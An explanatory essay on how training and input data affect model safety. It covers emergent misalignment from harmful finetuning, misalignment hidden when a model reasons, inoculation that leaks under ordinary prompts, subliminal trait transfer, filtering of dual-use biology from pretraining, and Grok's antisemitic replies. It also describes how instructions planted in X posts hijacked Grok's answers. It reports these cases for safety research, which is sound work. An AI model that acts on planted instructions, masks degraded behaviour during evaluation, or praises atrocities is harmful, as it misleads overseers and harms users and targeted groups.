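Steering in both directions is good evidence that these features can cause misalignment, but no single feature reproduces what finetuning does. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, whereas models trained on bad advice do both. Training on insecure code produced a different pattern of bad behaviour from training on the advice datasets, and none of the patterns matched any one feature. Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to the behaviour.

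Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Finetuning on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Steering Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, towards a single feature connected with jailbreaks raised the rate to 62%.

The features that increased most in finetuning were not the ones that caused the most misalignment when used for steering. In Qwen and Gemma 2, steering the finetuned models away from the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably remove the misalignment. A feature that can make a model misaligned is therefore not necessarily responsible for the misalignment that finetuning produces.

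Vetter's team also asked what text such features come from. These models' makers don't disclose their pretraining data, so the team used a million web documents from an open corpus instead. The documents that activated the features most strongly contained stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

They then finetuned models on these documents, which did not reliably cause misalignment. Finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same content did cause it. The reason may be the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written phrasing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Wang and colleagues found something similar with text written by people, which caused broad misalignment only when the finetuned model became slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

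Models such as GPT-4chan, which learned from raw forum threads, can produce abuse, but these results give little reason to expect them to be broadly misaligned as well. The results also don't justify removing every fictional villain from a pretraining corpus. None of these studies tested whether a model pretrained without stories about villains resists bad advice better, and such a model might be worse at recognising a villain.

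### How much harmful data it takes

Wang and colleagues tested how much bad training data it takes to misalign a model by mixing correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code caused mild misalignment only when it made up 75% of the data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% incorrect data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. Monitoring the feature might therefore give an earlier warning than testing the models' answers.

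In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) varied the share of harmful answers in finer steps. He used 6,000 medical questions from Turner's dataset and replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. Every model trained on the same questions for the same length of time. His main test was on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model that can reason in writing before it answers. He tested it with reasoning on and off, because operators can switch reasoning off to save time and money.

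One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, measured self-interest, defined as taking more resources, access or influence than a task needs. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with the model trained only on correct advice. It also shows how often the models gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in self-interest score, reasoning on | Change in self-interest score, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
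|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning off, behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice grew, although the small drop in self-interest score at 25% could be chance. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice looked as safe as the one trained on none. If a company tested that model only with reasoning on and then switched reasoning off to cut costs, its tests would have missed the worse behaviour.

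Even a little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the self-interest score fell by 21 points without reasoning but by only 5 points when the model wrote 256 tokens of reasoning first. Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an innocent answer, which would suggest deliberate concealment, in fewer than 2% of replies. One explanation he offers is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. He has not tested this by adding reasoning to the same examples.

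Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning mode, lost 19 points on self-interest at 75% harmful advice and 31 points at 100%. It lost 41 points with risky financial advice.

Kaplan's results cast doubt on whether OpenAI's 25% and 75% thresholds are real boundaries. Wang's grader counted only answers that were clearly malicious or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a model could get much worse before its score changed. Wang and colleagues also warn that much smaller shares of bad data can change a model's behaviour in other ways, and neither study establishes how much bad data is safe.

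Finetuning on correct advice also lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests, by 31 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning off and 19 points for Llama, compared with the original models. Kaplan had only 35 such requests and had not planned this comparison, but the result agrees with earlier findings that harmless finetuning can weaken refusals. Because of this effect, he compares the harmful datasets with correct advice rather than with the original model.

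Kaplan also put harmful material in the prompt instead of the training data. Before each test question, the original Qwen read 100 medical exchanges, written as though it had given the harmful answers. Its answers did not become more harmful or self-interested, although it more often ran out of space while reasoning and gave no answer. This is only weak evidence that reading harmful material is much safer than training on it, because Kaplan ran the test only with reasoning on, the setting that had hidden the effect of a 75% harmful training set. Vetter and colleagues cite other work in which narrow examples in a prompt caused emergent misalignment.

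The study has other limits. Both models are small, and the automatic classifier recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, so the medical figures are probably too low. In a first trial covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change even though self-interest clearly worsened, which gives some support to doubts about whether the misalignment is broad. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the behaviours that had changed most, so the table shows some of the worst effects rather than an average.

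### Inoculation

The security class example suggests a safer way to use harmful examples. If a request for flawed code prevents misalignment, a developer who can't remove bad examples could add context that accounts for them, which is called inoculation. The simplest form is inoculation prompting, in which the developer trains the model with a system prompt saying that it deliberately gives dangerous advice, and removes the prompt before release. In terms of the earlier example, the prompt has already selected the malicious character, so training should raise that character's weight less in other contexts.

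The method can fail when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to draw a clearer boundary by adding a new token to a model's vocabulary to name a "quarantine" mode. The token had no prior meaning that an ordinary prompt could evoke, but the model first had to learn what it meant.

They taught this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training that still uses next-token prediction. They trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, on 300 million tokens of artificial documents about AI systems that misbehave only in quarantine mode. In one document, an assistant plays down the symptoms of a possible heart attack, and a researcher notes that the assistant would normally tell the user to seek emergency care. The team mixed in an equal amount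 of ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's existing knowledge.

After training the model to hold conversations, the researchers finetuned it on Turner's dataset of harmful advice, using a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode. They also rewrote the answers in various styles, such as German or Shakespearean English, to check whether the model could keep a harmless habit while dropping the harmful one. Then they tested the model without the token.

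The midtraining reduced the rate of risky advice on new questions from 49% to 21%, and the average rate on six other tests of misalignment from 41% to 17%. The model still often answered in the style it had learned. But simple inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice and about equally good on the other tests.

The boundary also leaked. The researchers told the inoculated model in plain English that it was in a special mode, without using the new token:

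| System prompt during testing | Risky advice | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

The last prompt removed nearly all the protection. The same prompts had almost no effect before the harmful finetuning, so the finetuning had taught the model behaviour that ordinary words could bring back. Inoculation, like the corrections in the 4chan experiment, therefore seems a poor safeguard for an open-weight model.

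The midtraining did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement learning experiment, which rewarded the model for dangerous advice. The version trained on the widest mix of documents stayed close to zero misalignment in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one. When the task also required the model to follow formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

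The method was also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of special documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, possibly because the many descriptions of bad behaviour outweighed the statement that such behaviour belonged in quarantine. The method did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model. On a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced general misalignment but not risky advice.

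Some of the benefit may have little to do with safety, since documents in which quarantine mode made an assistant talk about baking also reduced misalignment, though by less. A special context may help simply because it differs from the one used in testing. O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend relying on the method yet.

### Subliminal learning

All these methods assume that a developer can tell which examples are harmful. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Subliminal Learning*. They took a "teacher" model that preferred owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then finetuned a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way.

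Betley's team instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 number sequences, then finetuned another copy of GPT-4o on the results without the instruction. The second copy became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. But the training data often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911, which could have contributed to the misalignment.

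Cloud's team filtered out such numbers, but according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the student model still inherited the misalignment and produced harmful output. Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

Cloud and colleagues said in 2025 that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, while the summary of the Nature paper says that this is mainly when it occurs. This strongly suggests that the numbers contain no hidden message in the usual sense, since a model from another family should be able to read one too. The signal more likely lies in small statistical patterns that affect only a closely related model. Alex Cloud told IBM for *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, "We don't know exactly how it works."

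Neither a human reviewer nor a toxicity classifier would find anything to flag in a list of such numbers. Removing suspicious examples doesn't help if the trait is spread across the innocent-looking ones. The risk is greatest when a developer uses one version of a model to generate training data for the next, which is common. The developer may filter the output carefully and still pass on a fault in the older version.

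It isn't clear how serious this is in practice. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the traits they studied, such as favourite animals and trees, too simple to show how more complex traits would transfer. Mixing in data from other sources might also weaken the effect.

Because the effect depends on a shared base model, developers can check where their training data came from. They can record which model wrote each dataset, test that model for misalignment before using its output, and generate the data with an unrelated model if they have doubts. They should also test the student, since a model trained on a clean dataset can still be misaligned.

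Looking at activations may also help. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tried this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* on OLMo 2, an open model that sometimes complied with harmful requests when the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They ranked its 378,341 preference pairs by comparing the change in the model's activations with the change each pair would encourage. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%, more than when an AI judge chose the pairs by reading them. However, the faults in that dataset were visible, because the preferred answers complied with harmful requests. It is still unknown whether the method would also find a dangerous trait in a list of numbers.

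## Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

The 4chan experiments suggest that a model may need some abusive text in its training data to avoid producing abuse. The worry with dangerous biology is that a reader might misuse accurate facts. Bengio and colleagues write that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

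Refusal training and classifiers suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without removing it. In the post *Deep Ignorance*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI argues that suppression is a plausible safeguard only when users reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. The group therefore tried to build an open-weight model that had never learned the material.

### A filter for dual-use biology

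EleutherAI, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some were trained with text about dual-use biology (knowledge that could be used for either medicine or weapons) and some without it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Deep Ignorance*.

The filter starts with keywords because inspecting every document closely would take too long. A language model extracted terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics in biology, and software searched the whole corpus for them. About 92% of its documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest could go to a small encoder, the same general type of model as DarkBERT. The team had finetuned the encoder on almost 200,000 examples to distinguish sensitive biology from ordinary biology and other text.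 It matters because a word like "pathogen" also appears in plenty of harmless text. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the encoder used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For one model, they skipped the encoder and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus. For another, they filtered the main corpus the same way and used the encoder only on the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, which had more specialised text. The encoder classified nearly half of the flagged documents in that last stage as harmless, so a good part of the 8.4% was probably harmless too.

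### What the filtered models had not learned

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its expert-written questions cover facts that are closely related to weapons work but harmless in themselves, so the score is only a proxy for real danger. The test also has a flaw similar to one in TruthfulQA. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

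O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They removed every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the answers alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model never saw the options together, and its choice was the answer to which it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Filtering also lowered the score on the ordinary multiple-choice version, but less than the best post-training method did.

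The researchers tested general ability with 53 subjects from the MMLU exam that have little to do with biology, along with tests of reading and common sense, and found no loss. They accept that removing so much text may have changed the models in ways that standard tests don't measure.

Even the unfiltered model was weak. The team stopped training once it had reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, only four points better than always choosing the longest answer. The experiment therefore shows that a filter that takes little compute can keep a small model from learning a modest amount of specialised knowledge. A much larger model might piece together more from the remaining text.

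### Putting the knowledge back

Filtering protects an open-weight model only if users can't easily reverse its effect. O'Brien's team tested this by finetuning the models on the same sensitive documents that had supplied the keywords, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the finetuning throughout, and the team reports that they were more than ten times as resistant as models with only post-training safeguards.

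The main comparison was with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Even finetuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This robustness also helps honest developers, who could otherwise remove a safeguard without noticing.

Ten thousand finetuning steps is still not much. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to finetune for a hundred steps could continue for thousands more. They expect the shortage of good data to be the real obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, because it includes test questions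 an attacker wouldn't need. But WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. The team leaves open how the effort of collecting data relates to the damage it does.

The researchers also tried to teach the models false biology, on the theory that correcting a false belief would be harder than filling a gap in knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive documents with errors, then mixed these versions into the last stage of pretraining. Adding the false documents had no clear benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous knowledge often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

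### Dangerous information in the prompt

The most important result for deciding what a model may read concerns retrieval. The team had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Experts would know the answers, and other people could easily find them in the abstract. The team tested the models once without the abstracts and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

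The filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. Filtering had kept facts out of the filtered models' parameters but had not affected their ability to read. A developer could spend months keeping a set of papers out of pretraining, then connect the model to a search engine that fetches them. The developer therefore has to decide separately what retrieval may supply.

Circuit breaking did better here because it made the models worse at using the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave the broadest protection. But no model withstood an attacker who both finetuned it and supplied the text, and anyone with an open-weight model can do both.

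O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can run the search can also read the pages, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the answer is in a single abstract, but less so when a strong model can compare many papers and explain them to a beginner, which this test didn't measure.

The same weakness can be an advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The researchers suggest storing sensitive material in a separate database and connecting the model to it only for trusted users. The company could then decide access user by user, which it can't do through the pretraining data. A vaccine laboratory would get full answers from the same model that serves the public, and the company could disconnect the database without retraining anything.

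Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, has since become more worried about over-reliance on filtering. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, he writes that companies may be treating it as a robust solution even though attackers can still finetune a model or put the filtered information in its prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will fail as models improve, and he wants open-weight developers to invest in stronger methods now.

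### Weapons text at the large companies

Anthropic tried filtering out a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document in a corpus with a classifier, removed those that scored above a threshold and pretrained a model on the rest. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool, so that the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data saw the same number of examples.

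The filtered model scored 30.8% on dangerous questions from WMDP, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered one. Since guessing gives 25%, the team counts only the part of the score above that:

reduction = 1 − (30.8 − 25)/(33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores for general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. Neither did scores for ordinary chemistry and biology, which a filter that removes too much would harm most.

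Filtering meaningfully reduced the model's measured advantage over guessing, but two thirds of it remained. That advantage was small to begin with, since the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance. The two studies used different models, tests and filters, so the smaller effect at Anthropic doesn't show that its filter was worse. It may have removed less material. The team chose a threshold that spared useful science, and a stricter one would presumably have removed more of it.

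Chen and colleagues also had trouble judging their classifiers. They compared six methods on artificial documents, and a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did best using a written policy. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned with a smaller finetuned model that had done almost as well. When they added Sonnet as a second check on documents the small model had flagged, filtering no longer helped, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. Reporting only the classifier's excellent test score would have given a very misleading picture of the filter.

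They didn't test whether finetuning could restore the lost knowledge. Other companies have published less. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, in which the company says it filtered its pretraining data "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the magazine that the large companies could easily do such work but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. Without details of what a company removed and how it checked the result, outsiders can't judge how well the filter worked.

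### Knowledge in a removable part

Filtering the training data withholds dangerous knowledge from every user, so a company that wanted a fuller model for vetted scientists would have to train a second one. Researchers are therefore looking for ways to confine dual-use knowledge to a part of the model that an operator can switch off. In principle, a developer can let sensitive text change only a reserved set of parameters and train the others on the rest of the corpus. Deleting the reserved set should then leave a model close to one trained on filtered data.

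One such method is GRAM, which was a spotlight paper at a machine-learning conference in 2026. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* presents it as joint research by the two companies. Anthropic says the method might make access control more robust. The company could publish the weights without the sensitive part and keep the complete version on its own servers for approved users. Anyone who stole the complete version would have everything, so the protection depends on the sensitive part being absent, not just switched off.

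Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest ones. Its experiments measured how well the models predict text about a subject, rather than what they could help a person do. The company also says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method, including filtering, to separate them cleanly.

### A genome model without human viruses

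Some developers of biological models have already made this choice publicly. A genome model learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text, by predicting each chemical letter from those before it. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) introduced Evo 2, a genome model the institute built with NVIDIA and several universities. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters from over 128,000 genomes, and anyone can download it. The peer-reviewed account, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), appeared in Nature.

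Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria. These viruses have uses in medicine and research.

The exclusion had the effect they wanted. Evo 2 handles the missing viruses poorly and does no better than chance on some tasks, according to ScienceBlog. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model returned only random DNA when prompted for such viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, similarly found that leaving out viral proteins noticeably lowered its scores on tests about viruses, according to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

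Leaving out dangerous biological data makes models less useful to virologists. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that the exclusion weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, and such predictions can serve public health as well as misuse. When one developer excludes this data, others can have a reason to train on it, and some researchers have responded by building their own models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* presents LucaVirus, a model made for virology, and says that technical and biosafety problems had limited what general models could do in the field.

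Others have kept viruses in the training data because they considered the risk small. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model of viral proteins, argues that only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans and that the model works with whole proteins rather than finer detail. The second reason seems stronger. A small percentage is weak reassurance because, in the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the corpus.

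Finetuning can restore at least part of the missing ability. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors finetuned Evo 2 on the kind of sequences its developers had excluded, and its predictions about human viruses improved, including for sequences it had not seen. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures how much finetuning it takes to recover what a model has lost. For the study, researchers trained protein models of many sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with different exclusions. The broadest exclusion removed all viral proteins and their relatives, and the narrowest removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans.

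Evo 2 is in a worse position than the models in *Deep Ignorance* in one respect. O'Brien's team could hope that attackers would struggle to collect good finetuning data, but many viral sequences are in public databases, where anyone can download them even if one developer excludes them from training.

### Grading new data by risk

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data itself. They come from Fordham University, RAND, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, and several of them study biosecurity. One of them, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers have no expert guidance on which data is risky, so some "make their best guess" and voluntarily leave out virus data.

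The Biosecurity Data Level framework sorts data into five levels based on what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to the similarly named laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | Data, in general terms | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Basic sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
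| 2 | How certain animal viruses behave | Verified identity, with physical security keys and watermarked data |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans behave | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | Virus variants more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening in advance, inside a secure computing environment |

The higher levels cover data that links a virus's genes to its effects. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model can't easily work out those effects from sequences alone, because cells and bodies are too complicated, so experimental measurements should matter most.

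In the secure environments, researchers bring their programs to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. If a scientist trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the environment should also prevent anyone from exporting the model's weights. Otherwise, much of the information in the data could leave with the model.

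The team wants Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it. A committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientists could appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. According to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Pannu, the framework would restrict about 1% of biological data.

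The proposal has a good deal of support, though it's easy to overstate. Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to the paper, more than 100 researchers at a conference endorsed data controls against harmful uses of AI, and the five levels are meant to help design such controls. A scientist could support data controls in general and still object to some of the levels.

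NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes controlling access to the tools as well, with stricter checks on users of riskier models. This would complement data restrictions, because restricting a model offers limited protection if people can rebuild it from open data, and restricting data does nothing about models already trained on it.

### Objections from open science

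Open data lets scientists check each other's work and build on it without asking permission, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open access should remain the rule. A new epidemic is the hardest case for their proposal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia author who otherwise admires the proposal, examines the early response to COVID-19. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using the early studies before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research would probably have belonged in level 3 or 4.

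The framework allows for this by lifting restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But in early January nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel would have had to decide without that evidence, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had first met. An automatic exception for any newly discovered human virus would solve much of the problem, but it would also open the data when little is known about how dangerous the virus is.

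Scientists also have reason to distrust access committees. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to release human genetic data, and that researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions with no real appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines and appeals, which would address this if a government paid for enough staff. Small laboratories would also depend on public money for the secure environments, which need enough computing power to train AI models.

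Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, object to the emphasis on risk. They call policy built around dual use reactive and want governments to promote the benefits of biological AI too, including through targeted investment. Other American proposals lean towards wider use of data. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* calls biological data especially important for unlocking AI's potential. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, criticizes the scattering of American biological data among incompatible collections and proposes managed access partly to fix this. His proposal suggests that controlling access need not make data less useful, since a well-run common system could give honest researchers more data than they have now.

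The restrictions also might not work. The framework covers only newly created data, so the sequences that people can already use to finetune Evo 2 would remain available. Pannu in effect replies that future data will be richer and that nobody can recall it once it is online. Her team acknowledges that other countries would have to adopt similar rules because data crosses borders easily.

It is also unclear how much data the rules would have to cover. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, says it is an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough or whether the controls would have to cover broader biological data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that withholding data may mean excluding large amounts of it, while the most competitive models are trained on as much as possible. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some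 models already predict how fit a virus will be from sequences alone. If models get better at this, the measurements in levels 3 and 4 will matter less, and the team says it would have to revise the levels. Restricting far more than 1% of biological data would be much harder to justify.

### Why facts may be easier to withhold than hatred

Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance*, but Maini and colleagues found that filtering harmful text made their model slightly less safe. O'Brien's team tested models from Maini's project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful finetuning any better than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that the results differ because the filters were meant to prevent different things. A model can usually learn a specific scientific result only from the few documents that contain it, whereas writing abuse or agreeing to a harmful request is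 a tendency that requires no precise knowledge.

This explanation is plausible. A model that has never seen a hate forum can still produce hate speech by combining the names of groups with ordinary words for contempt, but it can't work out the result of an experiment it has never read about from ordinary words. Withholding the facts also does users little harm, since most will never need the details of specialised virology, and the few who do can get them through a vetted database or a separate model.

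However, the evidence for the distinction is indirect, because the two projects used different models, filters and attacks. A fair test would involve removing both kinds of material from the same corpus and trying equally hard to restore each. The line between the two kinds is also less clear for biology as a whole than for a single fact, because a strong model might use the general science that remains to infer some of what a filter removed. Removing the general science as well would make the model useless to biologists.

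## Grok and the live feed of X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, reads posts on the social network X that may be only a minute old. A developer can filter dangerous biology out of a training corpus, but such a filter can't catch posts the chatbot reads after training. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and insulted Jews in public replies. xAI blamed faulty instructions that made the chatbot copy the tone of the posts around it.

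X carries many hateful posts, though it isn't a hate forum like /pol/. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Musk reinstated the accounts of avowed white supremacists after buying the site, and that antisemitic posts surged in the following months. xAI almost certainly knew this when it connected Grok to X. It gave Grok access deliberately but doesn't seem to have picked out the hateful posts, and in that respect Grok resembles Microsoft's Tay.

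### How posts reach Grok

Posts on X can influence Grok when it is trained on them, finds them in a search, or joins a conversation that includes them. X says on its help page that it may share public posts with xAI to train and finetune Grok, along with profiles, engagement figures and users' chats with the bot. Users can turn this off in their settings. Social Media Today quotes an earlier statement that Grok-1, the first model, had not been pretrained on X data.

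Grok can also search public posts and the web while it answers, and X says the chatbot decides whether to do so. The training opt-out doesn't cover search, so users who want to keep their posts out of Grok's answers have to make their accounts private.

The conversation matters when someone tags @grok in a public post. Grok then receives that post and earlier ones in the thread, so it can respond to a question as short as "is this true?" The probability of any particular answer can be written as

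p_θ(answer | s, t, r, q)

where θ is the model's parameters, s the system prompt, t the thread, r the posts and pages that a search returned, and q the user's question. Training on a hateful post changes θ, slowly and usually by very little. The same post in the thread or the search results changes t or r at once. The system prompt s contains no users' posts, but xAI can use it to make Grok distrust what it reads or imitate it.

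### One reply from question to answer

Suppose someone posts that a charity is hiding how it spends donations for flood victims. A second user replies that the charity is run by Jews and adds a slur. A third asks, "@grok is this true?"

The software collects the thread and places xAI's instructions in front of it. The hateful reply is part of the model's input, although the person asking may have meant only the first post, so Grok has to infer what "this" refers to.

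Grok may then search X for the charity's name. If the accusation is spreading at the time, many of the newest matching posts will come from the people spreading it. A search can return twenty posts that repeat one rumour, and Grok may treat them as twenty pieces of evidence. The charity's financial accounts, which could be used to check the accusation, may not have been posted.

Grok bases its answer on the thread, its instructions and what it learned in training. If the thread contains an unfounded accusation and a hateful reply with a slur, a careful answer would say that there is no evidence for the accusation and reject the slur. But if the instructions favour a bold answer in the style of the thread, the hateful reply becomes an example for Grok to imitate. X then publishes the answer, and other users can quote it and ask Grok about it. Later searches can find it, and it may end up in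 training data.

An outsider can exploit the search step. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer showed he could plant instructions for Grok 3 by posting them on X beside a made-up word. Anyone who then used the word in a question got a haiku praising a website for experimenting with AI. The programmer Simon Willison described the trick in *14 posts tagged “grok”* and reproduced it. He called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine when it comes to such attacks.

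Stelzer's trick isolates the effect of retrieval fairly well, since a new post changed Grok's answers without any change to the model or its system prompt. It is also data poisoning, and he could just as easily have planted something worse than a harmless haiku. But he used a word that appeared nowhere else, so his posts had no competition in the search results, and planting an answer to a common question would presumably be harder.

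### From "divisive facts" to MechaHitler

The events of July began when Musk complained about one of Grok's political answers. In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR notes that this has been true since at least 2001. Musk called the answer a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

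On 21 June, Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training Grok. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Musk had asked for true statements, so he did not set out to collect false ones, but replies to an open request like this need careful checking. It isn't publicly known whether xAI checked the replies or trained on any of them.

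On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend the company changed the public system prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and to make "politically incorrect" claims freely if it had good evidence for them. In a milder update two months earlier, the company had told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, according to Fortune (2025).

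Grok's worst replies came on 8 July. An X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which Czopek describes as a troll account, had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok wrote that a woman in a video screenshot was the account's owner and commented on the surname Steinberg with "every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. NPR found what appeared to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, four years before the flood, and the woman in it seemed to have no connection with the account.

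Users asked Grok what it meant by the phrase, and it answered with stereotypes about Jews. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, drew attention to the replies. When someone asked which historical figure could best deal with the "problem", Grok named Hitler and later described the methods of the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts then goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

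Grok stopped posting text that afternoon, then stopped posting images. The Grok account announced that xAI was deleting the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same day, as planned before the incident.

### xAI's account of the cause

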